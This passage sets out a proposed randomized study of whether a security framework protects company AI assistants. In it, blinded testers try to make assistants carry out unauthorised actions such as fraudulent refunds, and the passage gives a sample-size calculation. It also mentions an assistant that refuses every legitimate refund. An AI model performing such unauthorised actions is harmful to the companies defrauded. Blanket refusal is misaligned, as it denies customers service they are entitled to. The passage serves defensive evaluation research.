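2. They assign the companies to two groups at random. The first group gets the framework and 40 hours of help from a security engineer. The second gets the same amount of help without the framework, so that the engineer's work doesn't look like an effect of the framework.
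3. Six months later, testers attack a copy of every assistant without knowing which group it belongs to. They start with a fixed set of attacks, then have two days to adapt their methods to each assistant.
4. The main result is whether the testers can cause an unauthorised action, such as a fraudulent refund. They also count how many honest requests the assistant handles correctly, because an assistant that refused every refund would otherwise look perfect.
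5. The researchers compare the groups as originally assigned, including companies that never opened the framework. Leaving those out would compare the most diligent members of one group with everyone in the other.

Some companies in the second group will read a free document like OWASP's list even if the researchers don't give it to them, which would make the framework's effect look smaller than it is. The researchers should therefore ask every company what guidance it used and describe the result as the effect of supplying the framework.

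Staged attacks also make the study small enough to be practical. The approximate number of companies needed in each group is

companies per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of companies in the two groups that suffer a successful attack. The constant gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose real fraud through an assistant affects 10% of companies a year and the framework halves that to 5%. The study would need about 430 companies per group, and some frauds would go unnoticed. If the testers could defeat 60% of the assistants without the framework and 30% with it, about 40 companies per group would be enough. These percentages are invented, so a small pilot should come first to estimate the real ones.

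The researchers should record real losses for a year or more, since a framework that stops hired testers may not reduce fraud. They should also publish their analysis plan before the testers begin their attacks, and the framework's publisher should have no control over the results.

Researchers could study certification in a similar way through public programmes. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that creates a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against the state's safety and governance objectives. If more companies applied than the pilot could take, the state could choose among them by lottery, and researchers could then run the same attacks on the systems of accepted and rejected companies.
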